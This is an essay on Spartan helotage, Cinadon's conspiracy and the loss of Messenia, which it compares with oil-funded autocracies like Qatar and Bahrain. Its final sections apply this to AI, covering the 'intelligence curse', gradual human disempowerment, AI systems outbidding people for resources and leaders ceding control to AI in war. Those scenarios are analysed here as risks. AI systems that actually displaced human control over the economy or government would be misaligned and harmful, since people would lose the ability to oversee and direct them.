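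Political institutions provide a more concrete explanation. Devereaux, in *Collections*, a series of essays on ancient history, asks why the government did nothing about such an obvious decline. The citizen assembly could not propose or debate laws. It voted by shouting on whatever the magistrates and the council of elders put before it, and the council could overrule the result. The council was made up of the two kings and 28 men over sixty who served for life.

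Devereaux argues that the richest families gathered around the kings, who could arrange marriages for heiresses, appoint officers and help their friends get elected to the council. The men who controlled the agenda had therefore gained the most from the concentration of land. He admits that no ancient author describes the whole arrangement, but each part has some support. Those with the best reason to demand reform had already lost their votes. Even the poorer Spartiates who could still vote may not have wanted new citizens, since their rank was almost all that set them above everyone else.

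Events in the third century BC support this explanation. By then only a few hundred Spartiate households remained. King Agis IV proposed to divide the land into 4,500 lots for Spartiates and 15,000 for perioikoi, and offered his own estates first. The assembly backed him, the elders narrowly rejected the plan, and the ephors later had him executed. The next reformer, Cleomenes III, had four of the five ephors killed before he redistributed the land. Kennell observes that even these reformers looked for new citizens among perioikoi and mercenaries, never among the helots.

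### Cinadon's plan

Cinadon, one of the men who had been shut out, tried to overthrow the Spartiates sometime between 399 and 397 BC. Almost everything we know about him comes from Xenophon, who describes him as strong and brave but "not one of the peers". Most historians take this to mean he was an inferior.

Agesilaus had been king for less than a year when his seer warned him during a public sacrifice that the gods were revealing a terrible conspiracy. The signs at a second sacrifice were worse, and at the third the seer said they were what he would expect if the Spartans were surrounded by enemies. Within five days a man told the ephors that Cinadon was leading a plot.

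The informer said that Cinadon had taken him to the edge of the marketplace and told him to count the Spartiates. The informer counted one of the kings, the ephors, the elders and about forty others. Cinadon told him to regard these men as enemies and everyone else there, more than 4,000 people, as allies. Cinadon also pointed out one or two enemies at a time in the streets, and on each Spartiate estate one enemy, the master, and many allies.

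The ephors asked how many people were in the plot. The informer replied that only a few trustworthy men knew of it, but that the leaders claimed to know the secret feelings of all the helots, freedmen, inferiors and perioikoi, none of whom could hide their hatred when anyone mentioned the Spartiates.

They asked next about weapons. Cinadon had said that the plotters who served in the army had their own. To show how the others would be armed, he had taken the informer to the iron market, with its piles of knives, swords, spits, axes and sickles, and had added that the tools of farmers, carpenters and stonemasons would do well enough against unarmed men. Spartiates did not carry shields and spears on ordinary business in the city, and the plan seems to have been to attack them there by surprise. The informer didn't know the date, but he had orders to stay in the city.

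### The false mission

The ephors were alarmed. They did not convene even the small council that Xenophon calls the Little Assembly, but talked to some of the elders one at a time. They could have seized Cinadon at once, but they didn't know how many others were involved, and they wanted him to name his accomplices before those men heard of his arrest and escaped.

So the ephors, who had sent Cinadon on missions before, ordered him to go to Aulon, a town that Fornis places on the north-western border of Messenia, and bring back certain townsmen and helots. He was also to bring back a woman, said to be the most beautiful in the town, whom the authorities accused of corrupting the Spartans who went there. They gave him an official dispatch with the names.

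When Cinadon asked which young men he should take, the ephors told him to ask the eldest commander of the guard for six or seven who happened to be nearby. The commander already knew whom to send, and those men knew they were going to arrest Cinadon. The ephors also promised him three wagons to carry the prisoners, so that he would not suspect there would be only one prisoner. They sent cavalry behind the party in case of trouble.

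The guards seized Cinadon on the way and made him name his accomplices, and a horseman rode back to Sparta with the list. The ephors then arrested a seer called Tisamenus and the most influential of the others. Cinadon confessed everything after he was brought back to the city. When they asked why he had done it, he answered, "I wished to be inferior to no one in Lacedaemon." They put him and his companions in collars and had them whipped through the streets.

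### How far to trust Xenophon

Xenophon was not in Sparta at the time. He later became a friend and dependant of Agesilaus, and may well have heard the story from the king or from former ephors. Fornis regards his account as something like the official version, and lists scholars who are more suspicious. Martin Jehne thinks Xenophon used the episode to show that the gods favoured Agesilaus, whose claim to the throne had been disputed. John Lazenby suggests the affair may have been meant to distract from how the king had come to power.

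Xenophon is unlikely to have invented the whole story, although the omens help Agesilaus and the five days of suspense add drama. He admired Sparta and had little reason to make up a scene in which a few dozen citizens stand among thousands of people who hate them. The details about the wagons and the dispatch also sound like something an official remembered with pride. Aristotle mentions Cinadon too, as an example of what happens when a few men keep all the honours for themselves, but he may have read about him in Xenophon. Polyaenus, who collected military tricks in the second century AD, writes that the ephors executed the plotters in secret rather than in public.

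The report of what Cinadon said is less reliable than the account of his arrest. It reached Xenophon through the informer and then the ephors or the king, and everyone involved had reasons to exaggerate. Cinadon was trying to recruit a nervous man, the informer wanted the ephors to take him seriously, and the ephors had to justify what they had done.

The scene in the market can't be treated as a census either. If all 28 elders were there, the informer counted about 74 Spartiates, or one for every 54 other people. Spartiates were heavily outnumbered in the country as a whole, but by much less than that. They were not supposed to trade, so a market would show fewer of them, which suited Cinadon's point. The scene on the estates suggests that some masters were often on their land near Sparta, but Hodkinson warns against treating one episode as evidence for all helot farming.

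### Who was in the plot

Historians who think the helots were a constant danger have treated the conspiracy as one of their best examples. Fornis quotes Cartledge, who once called it an almost universal rising against the Spartiates. Fornis thinks helots had little or no part in it, because a few men could not have contacted tens of thousands of farmers, and no source mentions reprisals against helots or preparations for a revolt once the leaders were in custody. He also wonders what Cinadon could have offered them, since rebel helots had usually wanted to get away from Sparta and Cinadon wanted to join its elite.

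The people we can identify fit this view. Tisamenus came from a family of seers that had received Spartan citizenship before Plataea, so he had probably lost his own. Fornis suspects that the informer was an inferior as well, because Cinadon could hardly have walked a helot around the market and the estates without attracting notice. The ephors also believed the informer immediately, whereas those of the 470s had refused to act on helots' word against the regent Pausanias. His decision to talk is a good reason to doubt that everyone outside the citizen body hated the Spartiates.

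Fornis also takes the public whipping as a sign that the plot had little support, because he assumes the crowd joined in, but Xenophon doesn't say who did the whipping.

Even if no helot knew of the plan, Cinadon may have been counting on them. The helots of the 460s had risen within hours of a disaster in Sparta, apparently without any plan, and a massacre of citizens in the marketplace might have had the same effect. He needed only a small armed group to begin the massacre, and it would have come from men whom the state had trained, armed and employed but denied a vote. Cinadon himself had made arrests on the ephors' orders, which gave him good reason to think he was as useful as any Spartiate.

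Cinadon had to recruit, and any man he approached could report him to the ephors. Once one of the 4,000 people in the market had told the ephors whom to arrest, they did not need to fight the rest. Cinadon's job also helped them catch him, because an order to leave the city on police work was not unusual for him.

The ephors made no attempt to bring the inferiors back into the citizen body, and plots inside Sparta did not stop. During the Theban invasion of 370/369 BC, according to Plutarch, about 200 disaffected men seized a strong position in the city. Agesilaus walked up to them almost alone, told them they had misunderstood his orders, and sent them off in small groups to different posts. They went because they thought he had not realised what they were doing. That night he had about fifteen of them arrested and killed. Fornis thinks these men were probably inferiors too, though other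 historians take them for citizens. Plutarch adds that a larger group, certainly of Spartiates, was meeting secretly in a house, and that Agesilaus had them put to death without trial.

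## The loss of Messenia and the survival of helotage in Laconia

Sparta lost Messenia after a battlefield defeat in which helots played no recorded part. In 371 BC the main Greek cities swore a general peace. Thebes wanted to swear for all of Boeotia, the region around it, but the Spartan king Agesilaus offered only to strike the Thebans out of the treaty. Sparta's other king, Cleombrotus, already had an army nearby. Xenophon writes that one speaker, Prothous, urged the Spartans to disband it, as they had just sworn to do. The assembly thought he was talking nonsense and ordered Cleombrotus to attack unless Thebes gave the other Boeotian cities their independence.

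### From Leuctra to Mount Ithome

At Leuctra, the Spartans stood no more than twelve deep. The Thebans stood at least fifty deep because they reckoned that if they broke the king's division, the rest would be easy. The Spartan cavalry, placed in front of the infantry, was very poor. Rich citizens reared the horses, but the riders were the least fit and least eager men, who were given a horse and whatever weapons were available only when the army marched. The Theban cavalry drove them back into their own infantry. Cleombrotus and more than half of his Spartiates died. The surviving officers decided not to fight again for the bodies, partly because their allies had lost heart and some of them were not even sorry about the result.

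Over the next year and a half, Sparta's allies in the Peloponnese began to leave it. The people of Mantinea, who had been living in separate villages, reunited their city and walled it, although Agesilaus went to ask them to wait. Other cities of Arcadia, the region north of Laconia, joined them in a league and asked the Thebans for help. When the Theban army arrived in the winter of 370/369 BC, Agesilaus had already gone home and dismissed his troops. The Thebans considered going home too, because they had heard that Laconia was hard to enter and expected the Spartans to fight best in their own land.

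Visitors from Laconia helped change their minds. Men from Caryae, a town on the northern border, reported that the country was undefended and offered to guide the army, on pain of death if they were lying. Some perioikoi promised to revolt as soon as the Thebans appeared, and said that others were already ignoring Sparta's call to arms. Some perioikoi later helped the Thebans attack Gytheum, Sparta's naval base. In the 460s, as far as we know, only two towns of perioikoi had joined the rebels.

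Xenophon says that many of the perioikoi revolted that winter, "and the helots to a man". He can't be right about the helots, because he also reports that more than 6,000 of them enlisted to defend Sparta. The sentence comes from a passage praising the small city of Phlius for its loyalty to Sparta, and Phlius looked better if nearly everyone else had deserted.

The Theban general Epaminondas did not take Sparta. His army burned its way to the coast, then began to shrink as his Peloponnesian allies went home with their plunder. Luraghi (2008), in *The liberation of Messene*, thinks he probably entered Messenia from the north, because the direct road over Mount Taygetus would have been difficult for a large army in winter. No ancient source mentions any resistance in Messenia, and Luraghi finds it hard to believe there was any.

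According to the University of Cincinnati's *A Case of Liberation*, many Messenians revolted once Epaminondas had invaded Laconia. By then the Spartans were defending their own city and could not march west. The rebels of the 460s had held Mount Ithome for years against a Spartan army and won only the right to leave. This time a foreign army supported the rebels and stayed long enough to found a city.

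### The walls of Messene

Epaminondas built the new city at the foot of Mount Ithome. It was first called Ithome and later Messene. Müth's *The historical context of the city wall of Messene* describes a mixed population of freed helots, perioikoi, descendants of exiles and other willing settlers. The city had a stone wall about nine kilometres long, at a time when most Greek cities still built their walls of mud brick on a stone base.

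Pausanias wrote that the builders worked to the music of flutes and finished within days. Diodorus gives 85 days, though he may mean the whole Theban campaign. Müth treats both accounts as flattering exaggerations, but she finds signs of haste in the wall itself. Stepped joints in the masonry show where one team's section met another's, so several workshops must have been building at once.

Müth argues that without these fortifications Messene would probably not have lasted its first few months. That seems too strong, because by her own account of the building work the walls were probably unfinished by then. Sparta's exhaustion and the garrison the Thebans left behind must have protected the city at first. Her argument works better for later years. Around 300 BC the Macedonian king Demetrius the Besieger failed to take Messene and was lucky to survive a catapult bolt through the jaw. In 201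 BC the Spartan ruler Nabis got into the lower town but could not capture the citadel on Ithome, and he slipped out through another gate when a relief force approached.

The Spartans refused to recognise the new state. They claimed Messenia by right of conquest and said that the Thebans had settled it with Sparta's slaves, an argument that persuaded some other Greeks. The dispute helped wreck several attempts at a general peace. In 362 BC, after the Spartans fought the Thebans again, the Messenians signed a treaty as a free people over Spartan objections.

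### What Sparta lost and what it kept

Kennell puts the loss at a third of Sparta's territory, more than half of its arable land and most of its helots. Families whose estates lay mainly in Messenia must have been ruined. But Sparta still had enough land for its citizens, because there were so few of them. The lower estimate of Spartiate land before the loss is 115,000 hectares. If Sparta kept 45% of that, a thousand citizens could have had about 52 hectares each, more than twice the earlier average.

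Helotage also continued in Laconia. The revolt there faded out or the Spartans suppressed it. Kennell thinks these helots stayed under Spartan rule because, unlike the Messenians, they had no collective identity to set them apart from their masters, and he denies that they lacked spirit.

Identity is probably only part of the explanation. Epaminondas gave the Messenians a walled city and a garrison, while in Laconia his army burned farms and left. Laconian helots who had rebelled still lived within easy reach of Sparta after the Thebans had gone. Identity may have affected what Epaminondas chose to do, because he could present Messenia to other Greeks as a lost country and call its exiles home, which nobody could easily do for the land around Sparta.

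Fewer than ten sources mention Laconian helots in the following centuries, but all of them indicate that helotage survived. Aristotle still described helots as farmers who were prone to revolt because of harsh treatment. In 272 BC Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece, attacked Sparta on behalf of Cleonymus, a Spartan who claimed the throne. Cleonymus's friends and helots decorated his house, expecting Pyrrhus to dine there after his victory, but the attack failed.

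By the middle of the third century BC, perhaps only a hundred rich men owned the land. Kennell argues that the helots, who had once fed a broad class of warriors, now produced wealth for this small elite. Some of these men bred horses, which needed plenty of pasture but fewer workers than growing grain did.

### Cleomenes III and the sale of freedom

King Cleomenes III divided the Spartans' land into equal lots in 227 BC. The new owners were not supposed to plough, so they needed helots to farm the land. Kennell thinks Cleomenes left the helots where they were and assigned the produce of each piece of land to its new holder. Moving the helots to match the new lots would have broken up whole communities.

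On this view, the state also took control of the helots from the rich. The evidence is a sentence by Strabo, a geographer of the first century BC, who wrote that the Spartans held the helots as "sort of public slaves" and told them where to live and what tasks to do. The sentence follows Strabo's summary of a much older account by Ephorus, but Hodkinson noticed that the sentence itself must be Strabo's own. Kennell therefore takes it as a description of helotage after Cleomenes. He may be right, but Strabo names a legendary early king in the same passage and does not mention Cleomenes.

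By 223 BC Antigonus Doson, king of Macedon, had taken city after city from Cleomenes and confined him to Laconia. Plutarch (1921) writes in *Agis and Cleomenes* that Cleomenes freed every helot who could pay five Attic minas, which raised 500 talents. A talent was 60 minas, so about 6,000 helots must have bought their freedom. Cleomenes also armed 2,000 men with Macedonian equipment.

Most historians think these 2,000 soldiers were freed helots, and Kennell defends that reading of the Greek. But Sizov, in *Клеомен III и освобождение илотов* ("Cleomenes III and the liberation of the helots"), thinks Cleomenes sold freedom purely to raise money and probably drew the 2,000 from his mercenaries. The terms of the offer support Sizov on the motive, because a king who mainly wanted soldiers would be unlikely to choose them by their ability to pay. But Cleomenes needed both money and men, and he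 could have armed some of the helots who bought their freedom afterwards.

Antigonus still destroyed Cleomenes' army at Sellasia, north of Sparta, in 222 BC, and Cleomenes fled to Egypt. Antigonus restored the old citizen body, which ended any hope the freed helots had of joining it. Kennell doubts that Antigonus enslaved them again, since even a much harsher conqueror in 188 BC let former slaves keep their freedom if they agreed to leave Laconia.

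Over the next fifteen years Spartans massacred and exiled one another in a series of coups. The surviving evidence is thin, but it contains no record of a helot revolt in this period, even though a divided ruling class should have given the helots their best opportunity since 370/369 BC.

### Nabis and the Romans

Nabis ruled Sparta from about 207 to 192 BC. He exiled the rich, gave their property to his supporters and mercenaries, and freed slaves. Most modern historians say these slaves were helots, and a few credit him with abolishing helotage.

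Kennell thinks he probably freed no helots. Spartans also owned ordinary slaves, and a dialogue attributed to Plato lists helots as only one kind of slave they owned. After defeating Sparta in 188 BC, the Achaean League, a federation of Peloponnesian cities, sold 3,000 people. Pausanias calls them helots, but better sources describe them as new citizens whom Sparta's "tyrants" had enrolled, including foreign mercenaries as well as freed slaves.

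The helots' own conduct makes it unlikely that Nabis had abolished helotage. When a Roman-led army approached in 195 BC, he accused some helots of planning to desert, and his men beat them to death in every district of the city. Strabo adds that helots were among the first to go over to the Romans. Nabis could still have freed some helots, which would have given the others even more reason to leave.

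The Romans took the coastal towns of Laconia from Sparta. Kennell, following Jean Ducat, thinks the Romans also freed the helots who had joined the Roman side, because Strabo says that these helots received "a sort of constitution" along with the perioikoi. Strabo dates the end of helotage only to "the Roman dominion", which could mean the years of Roman influence after 195 BC or the conquest of Greece in 146 BC. Some historians have argued for a date as late as the reign of Augustus, and Cartledge says only that helotage had ended by the close of the first millennium BC.

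### How stable was it?

The length of Spartan rule in Messenia depends on where one starts counting. Epaminondas, on trial for his life, said he had freed the country after 230 years of subjection, which implies a conquest around 600 BC. Parker points out that this figure is older than the chronologies of Hellenistic scholars. The *Description of Greece* gives 287 years from the fall of Eira, a Messenian stronghold, which puts the conquest in the 650s. Van Wees counts about three centuries from the first conquest. Müth dates the first war to the late eighth century, which would make Spartan rule nearly 350 years long.

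| | Messenia | Laconia |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Spartan rule over helots | Between the late eighth century and about 600 BC | Unknown |
| End | 370/369 BC | Probably between 195 and 146 BC |
| Length | About 230 to 350 years | Over 400 years, if it began by 600 BC |
| Well-attested revolts | 460s; 370/369 BC | 370/369 BC; probably the 460s |
| Revolts that ended Spartan rule without a foreign army | None | None |

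Sparta was less secure than two well-attested revolts in roughly three centuries may suggest. A regime that has kept power is secure only if it could also have kept it after a serious loss. Sparta suffered two serious losses. After the earthquake of about 464 BC, its allies came to help and it kept Messenia. After its defeat at Leuctra, many of its allies joined the enemy and it lost Messenia within two years. The helots may have been just as ready to revolt both times, and much of the difference in outcome came from whether other states' armies helped Sparta or fought it.

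Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BC and lost its fleet, its walls and its empire, but 35 years later it was strong enough for Spartan envoys to beg for its help against Thebes. Sparta never recovered in the same way after losing Messenia. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Spartans had refused to let Thebes destroy Athens, while Epaminondas set out to make Sparta's loss permanent. But he could do so by freeing people who already lived on the land and had good reason to defend it against their former masters.

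Laconia's history also shows that a foreign army was not enough by itself to free the helots. Kennell counts eight invasions between Leuctra and 188 BC, and most left helotage in place. Pyrrhus wanted to put his own candidate on the throne, and Antigonus went home within days of taking Sparta. An invader was of little use to the helots unless he gained something by freeing them, so a weak Sparta could keep its helots for nearly two centuries as long as its enemies had other aims.

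Sparta gave up a great deal to keep its helots. Its citizens spent their lives in military training, and it refused to share their privileges with the free men who could have refilled its army. When it ran short of soldiers or money, it freed some of the helots whose labour supported it. For years it also turned down peace treaties that would have recognised Messene.

In the later period, Sparta may also have had to fortify the countryside. When the Roman historian Livy describes the helots whom Nabis killed, he uses a word that Kennell takes to mean people who lived in or around forts. One possible example, on a hill north of Sparta, has 22 towers and encloses about six hectares. If Kennell is right, garrisons in such places protected the helots and their crops from invaders and also kept watch on the helots.

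## Oil states: rule that does not depend on the subjects' labour

The Spartiates always depended on helot labour. Even the hundred or so rich men who owned the land in the third century BC lived off what helots grew. Modern oil states are a rough test of the opposite case, because a government that sells oil or gas abroad can pay its officials and soldiers even if most of its people produce little and pay no tax.

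### How a rentier state works

In economics, "rent" means income above what it costs to produce something. Oil earns a lot of it, because a barrel often sells for several times what it cost to pump. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning, a state that receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states where the money goes directly to the government and only a few people help to earn it (Ross 2013, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*).

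When a government tries to raise taxes, people often demand more say in how it spends the money. A government with oil revenue can avoid much of this pressure by keeping taxes low. It can also spend freely on public jobs, subsidies and favours for possible opponents. Ross describes a field experiment by Laura Paler in Blora, a district of Indonesia, that supports the first part of this argument. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not.

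Paying taxes or tribute does not by itself give people influence, though. Helots may have handed over half of every harvest, but they had no vote. Taxpayers gain a say when they can hide or withhold enough money that the government would rather bargain with them than use force. Oil revenue weakens their influence if it removes the government's reason to bargain.

### The evidence that oil helps autocracies last

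Ross looked at 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they later became independent. By 2006, none with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy. He also cites a statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some scholars use the term political "resource curse" to mean a loss of democracy, others the survival of existing autocracies, and others political stability in general. The evidence is strongest for the survival of autocracies.

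Oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Many of the largest producers are in the Middle East, for example, and might have remained autocracies without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to account for this by comparing each country with itself as its income from oil and minerals rose and fell, using data going back to 1800. They found that, of 53 countries that relied on such resources, only eight became less democratic as resource wealth grew, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Their wider statistical tests, on up to 163 countries, also found no evidence that resource wealth harms democracy.

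Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, a country's own past can't show what would have happened to it without oil. The oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. Second, most of the years in the data are from before governments had much oil money. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. According to one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

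Andersen and Ross calculated the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy in any given year. They counted a country as an oil producer if its oil income was more than $100 per person.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Oil made almost no difference to an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy before 1980, but it made a large difference afterwards. At the rates for 1981 to 2002, an autocracy without oil had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy within those 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer. Among countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the yearly rate was 0.74%, which gives a 15% chance over the same period.

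The second objection is persuasive because it explains why Haber and Menaldo found no effect in two centuries of data, while studies of recent decades usually found one. The table doesn't adjust for other differences between countries, but Andersen and Ross also find the effect in tests that do. They admit they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. The effect is also fairly small. By their estimate, oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

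Another way to separate oil from other causes is to look at when countries found it. A ruler can order a search for oil but can't choose the year in which it succeeds. Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, used this luck to study more than 500 autocrats between 1868 and 2011. After the discovery of a giant oil or gas field, a ruler's risk of losing power in a domestic coup fell by 30 to 50%, mostly because opponents waited longer before attempting one. Coups often failed even without a discovery; 63% of all attempts in the data failed.

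Oil seems to have done more to protect rulers, by giving them extra money, than to encourage coups by making power more valuable to rivals. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocratic groups, and that it raises military spending. Autocrats with oil still need soldiers, even if they need little from taxpayers. Good Authority's summary of the research, *How oil helps dictatorships survive*, explains that oil money makes it easier to buy the army's support.

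### Qatar and its foreign workers

About a tenth of Qatar's roughly three million residents are citizens, and foreigners make up well over nine-tenths of the workforce. There are eight or nine foreigners for every citizen, so Qatari citizens are a smaller minority than the Spartiates and their families were, even on the highest of Scheidel's estimates. Most employed citizens work for the state. Citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive free or heavily subsidised services.

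In Qatar, as in Sparta, a small hereditary citizen body lives comfortably among a much larger population that does most of the work and has no political rights. But the Spartiates made up their city's army and voted in its assembly, while Qatar's ruling family makes the important decisions. Qatari citizens elected most of the advisory council only once, in 2021. In a referendum three years later, about 90% of voters agreed to abolish those elections. A vote held by an autocratic government is weak evidence of what people privately think, but there was little open resistance to the change.

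Unlike helots, the foreign workers come under contract, earn wages and expect to go home. Many of the poorest men live in dormitories without their families, so they don't have the villages and long-standing ties that helped Messenians act together. The workers' right to stay depends on having a job. In August 2022, at least 60 workers protested in Doha because their employer had not paid them for months. The police arrested them, and the government deported some.

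When the rebels left Mount Ithome, Sparta lost farmers it could not easily replace, whereas a Gulf government can recruit workers from several poor countries at once. In 1990, after Yemen refused to support military action against Iraq, Saudi Arabia withdrew the special status of Yemeni workers, and around 800,000 went home. Saudi employers hired workers from other countries instead.

Qatar's rulers therefore still depend on labour, and the country would stop functioning within days if all the foreigners left. But they hardly depend on their own citizens' labour, and they can replace any particular foreign worker. Ross mentions a theory that immigration paid for with oil money makes it easier for governments to block democratic movements. Qatar suggests how this might work, since the foreign workers who could shut down the economy are easy to deport, and citizens have little reason to strike.

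### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain is a harder case because it has less oil and many citizens with old grievances. The ruling Al Khalifa family, who are Sunni Muslims, conquered the islands in 1783. Most citizens are Shia, and many regard themselves as descendants of the people who lived there before the conquest. Bahrain resembles Messenia more closely than Qatar does, though its Shia are legally free citizens who can own property and have voted for a parliament with limited powers.

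In February 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the king of Bahrain announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, to every Bahraini family. Large demonstrations began a few days later anyway. Protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama, and demanded an elected government. Some wanted to end the monarchy.

The government had long kept most Shia out of the army and police. It recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Syria and Jordan instead, and gave many of them citizenship. These men usually had no relatives among the protesters, and their jobs and right to live in Bahrain depended on the rulers. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived. They guarded important sites, which left Bahrain's forces free to clear the roundabout two days later. An independent commission appointed by the king later linked 35 deaths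 to the unrest, five of them among the security forces.

The main trade union federation also called general strikes in support of the protests. Employers, including the state, dismissed more than 4,000 people, many of whom later got their jobs back. Foreigners did most of the work in private companies, which must have made a strike by citizens less damaging. Neighbouring states also promised the government $10 billion in aid.

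Sparta had also called in allies against the rebels on Ithome, but sent the Athenians home for fear that they would change sides. Bahrain's rulers had less reason to worry about the Saudis, whose own monarchy did not want a Shia uprising to succeed next door. The bigger difference is that Sparta armed thousands of helots, while Bahrain's government armed hired outsiders and kept weapons away from the people it feared.

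### From oil to AI

Some writers on AI predict an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply than people, companies would earn their profits from machines, and governments would get most of their revenue from those companies. Neither would gain much by paying for schools, training or health care. People who had lost their wages would also have less money to fund resistance.

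The analogy with oil states might understate the problem. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and keep order, and because oil runs out, a sensible ruler has some reason to develop other industries. AI could do the administrative work as well, and it would not run out. However, one government can control an oil field, while cheap AI might be available to almost anyone.

This outcome could come about without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies serve human needs largely because they rely on people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to one that handed decisions to faster machines. Firms and students might stop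 investing in human skills even before AI made those skills obsolete, because they expected it to.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or public payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. They also warn that governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent their citizens.

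In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a worst case that he calls a tail risk, one that is unlikely but would be catastrophic. He begins with the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when European elites gave up some wealth and power because strikes and riots threatened their safety and their factories. If machines could replace the workers, elites would have no material reason to pay for a basic income or keep public schools open.

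Carvalho's example is a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes, and spends the profit on food, clothes and servants. With advanced AI, it could use the factory to make robots that would grow its food, sew its clothes and clean its house. The family would hardly need to buy or sell anything, so the government would have almost nothing to tax. He imagines a few such families in "palace households" that have cut their ties to everyone else. In the most extreme version, the rest of humanity has disappeared.

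He compares these families with feudal lords, who could not do without stewards, blacksmiths and peasants. The Spartiates depended just as much on the helots who fed them, but still used the krypteia against them. Dependence seems to have helped European workers because they could organise, stop production and frighten governments, which helots could rarely do. Carvalho is right that automation would take away this power, but people who have never been able to use it would have less to lose.

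The danger would be smaller if advanced AI were cheap to develop and run. A few companies would find it harder to dominate the world economy, and poorer countries could have their own systems. But Carvalho thinks rulers might still stop needing workers, no matter how many companies sold the machines.

### Norway and the price of consent

Norway, the obvious counterexample, has produced oil since the 1970s, is still a democracy, and has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a public fund. Its case is broadly consistent with the statistical evidence, which shows that oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive. Ross reports that studies of oil's effect on democracies disagree. Some find that it makes them more stable, while others find no effect or a greater risk of breakdown in poorer countries.

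Norway had competitive elections, honest officials and a free press before it found oil. Countries that are already well governed when AI replaces most work may therefore have a good chance of sharing the gains. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, and their government needs them to. So Norway shows that a democracy can manage a great deal of oil money, but not whether one would survive if its people's work became worthless.

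*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that governments act before that happens by taxing the value of the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process for their final customers. The country where people used the model would collect the tax, even if the AI company was based elsewhere. The tax could replace some of the lost revenue from taxes on wages, but it would not give rulers a new reason to need their people's work.

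Irwin and colleagues also write, wrongly, that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman is in fact a good example of a ruler spending oil money on his people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared it with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Over the same period, Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

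Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which they argue makes oil rulers more generous. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a serious rebellion in the south, and public services helped him win people over. Ross notes that very large oil wealth tends to prevent civil war, probably because governments can buy off rebels and spend more on security. Equatorial Guinea and Saudi Arabia both had enough oil money to be in this safer group, though they spent it very differently.

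Very high output would let a ruler support everyone with a smaller share of it. Suppose an economy produces $50,000 per person and a decent life costs $20,000. Supporting everyone would take 40% of output. If machines raised output tenfold and prices stayed the same, it would take only 4%. A ruler might gladly pay that to avoid even a small risk of revolt, or out of ordinary decency. If competition for land and energy made the same life four times as expensive, the share would be 16%, still well below 40%.

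This is the best reason to doubt Carvalho's worst case. Rulers would need only a weak motive to keep people alive and comfortable, and most people have at least some concern for others. But a ruler could also stop paying his subjects at little loss to himself, and people who lived on his payments would have few ways to make him continue. If automated police and soldiers removed the threat of revolt, they would remove the motive that seems to have mattered most in Oman.

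### Whether the owners would keep their place

The blog essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that the owners of AI would lose their power too, rather than stay in charge as assumed so far. Once machines did all the work, shareholders would contribute nothing and have only a claim to the profits, which would depend on the state's willingness to enforce it. In a serious war the government would take over their companies, and the AI systems would work as before under new owners.

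Governments usually hesitate to seize businesses because the people who run them may leave or stop investing. The essay argues that obedient machines would do neither. The oil nationalisations of the 1970s support this part of the argument, since governments took valuable assets from some of the world's most powerful companies and kept selling oil. Owners might still protect themselves by joining the government. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to merge with parts of the American security state, in which case there might be no separate government to take their property.

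In the last step of the essay's argument, human leaders lose control as well. They need sleep and understand only a fraction of the information their machines hold, so countries that leave more decisions to AI win wars against countries that don't. People end up as "self-made helots". This step is more speculative, because it assumes that governments would keep handing over authority even when they could see that they were losing control. The comparison with helots is also loose, since the humans in this scenario do no work that anyone needs.

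### How much work AI can do

All these arguments depend on machines being able to replace most human workers. One way to measure progress towards this is to give AI systems jobs that people have already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis, which had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the professional's.

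In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3% of them when run at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

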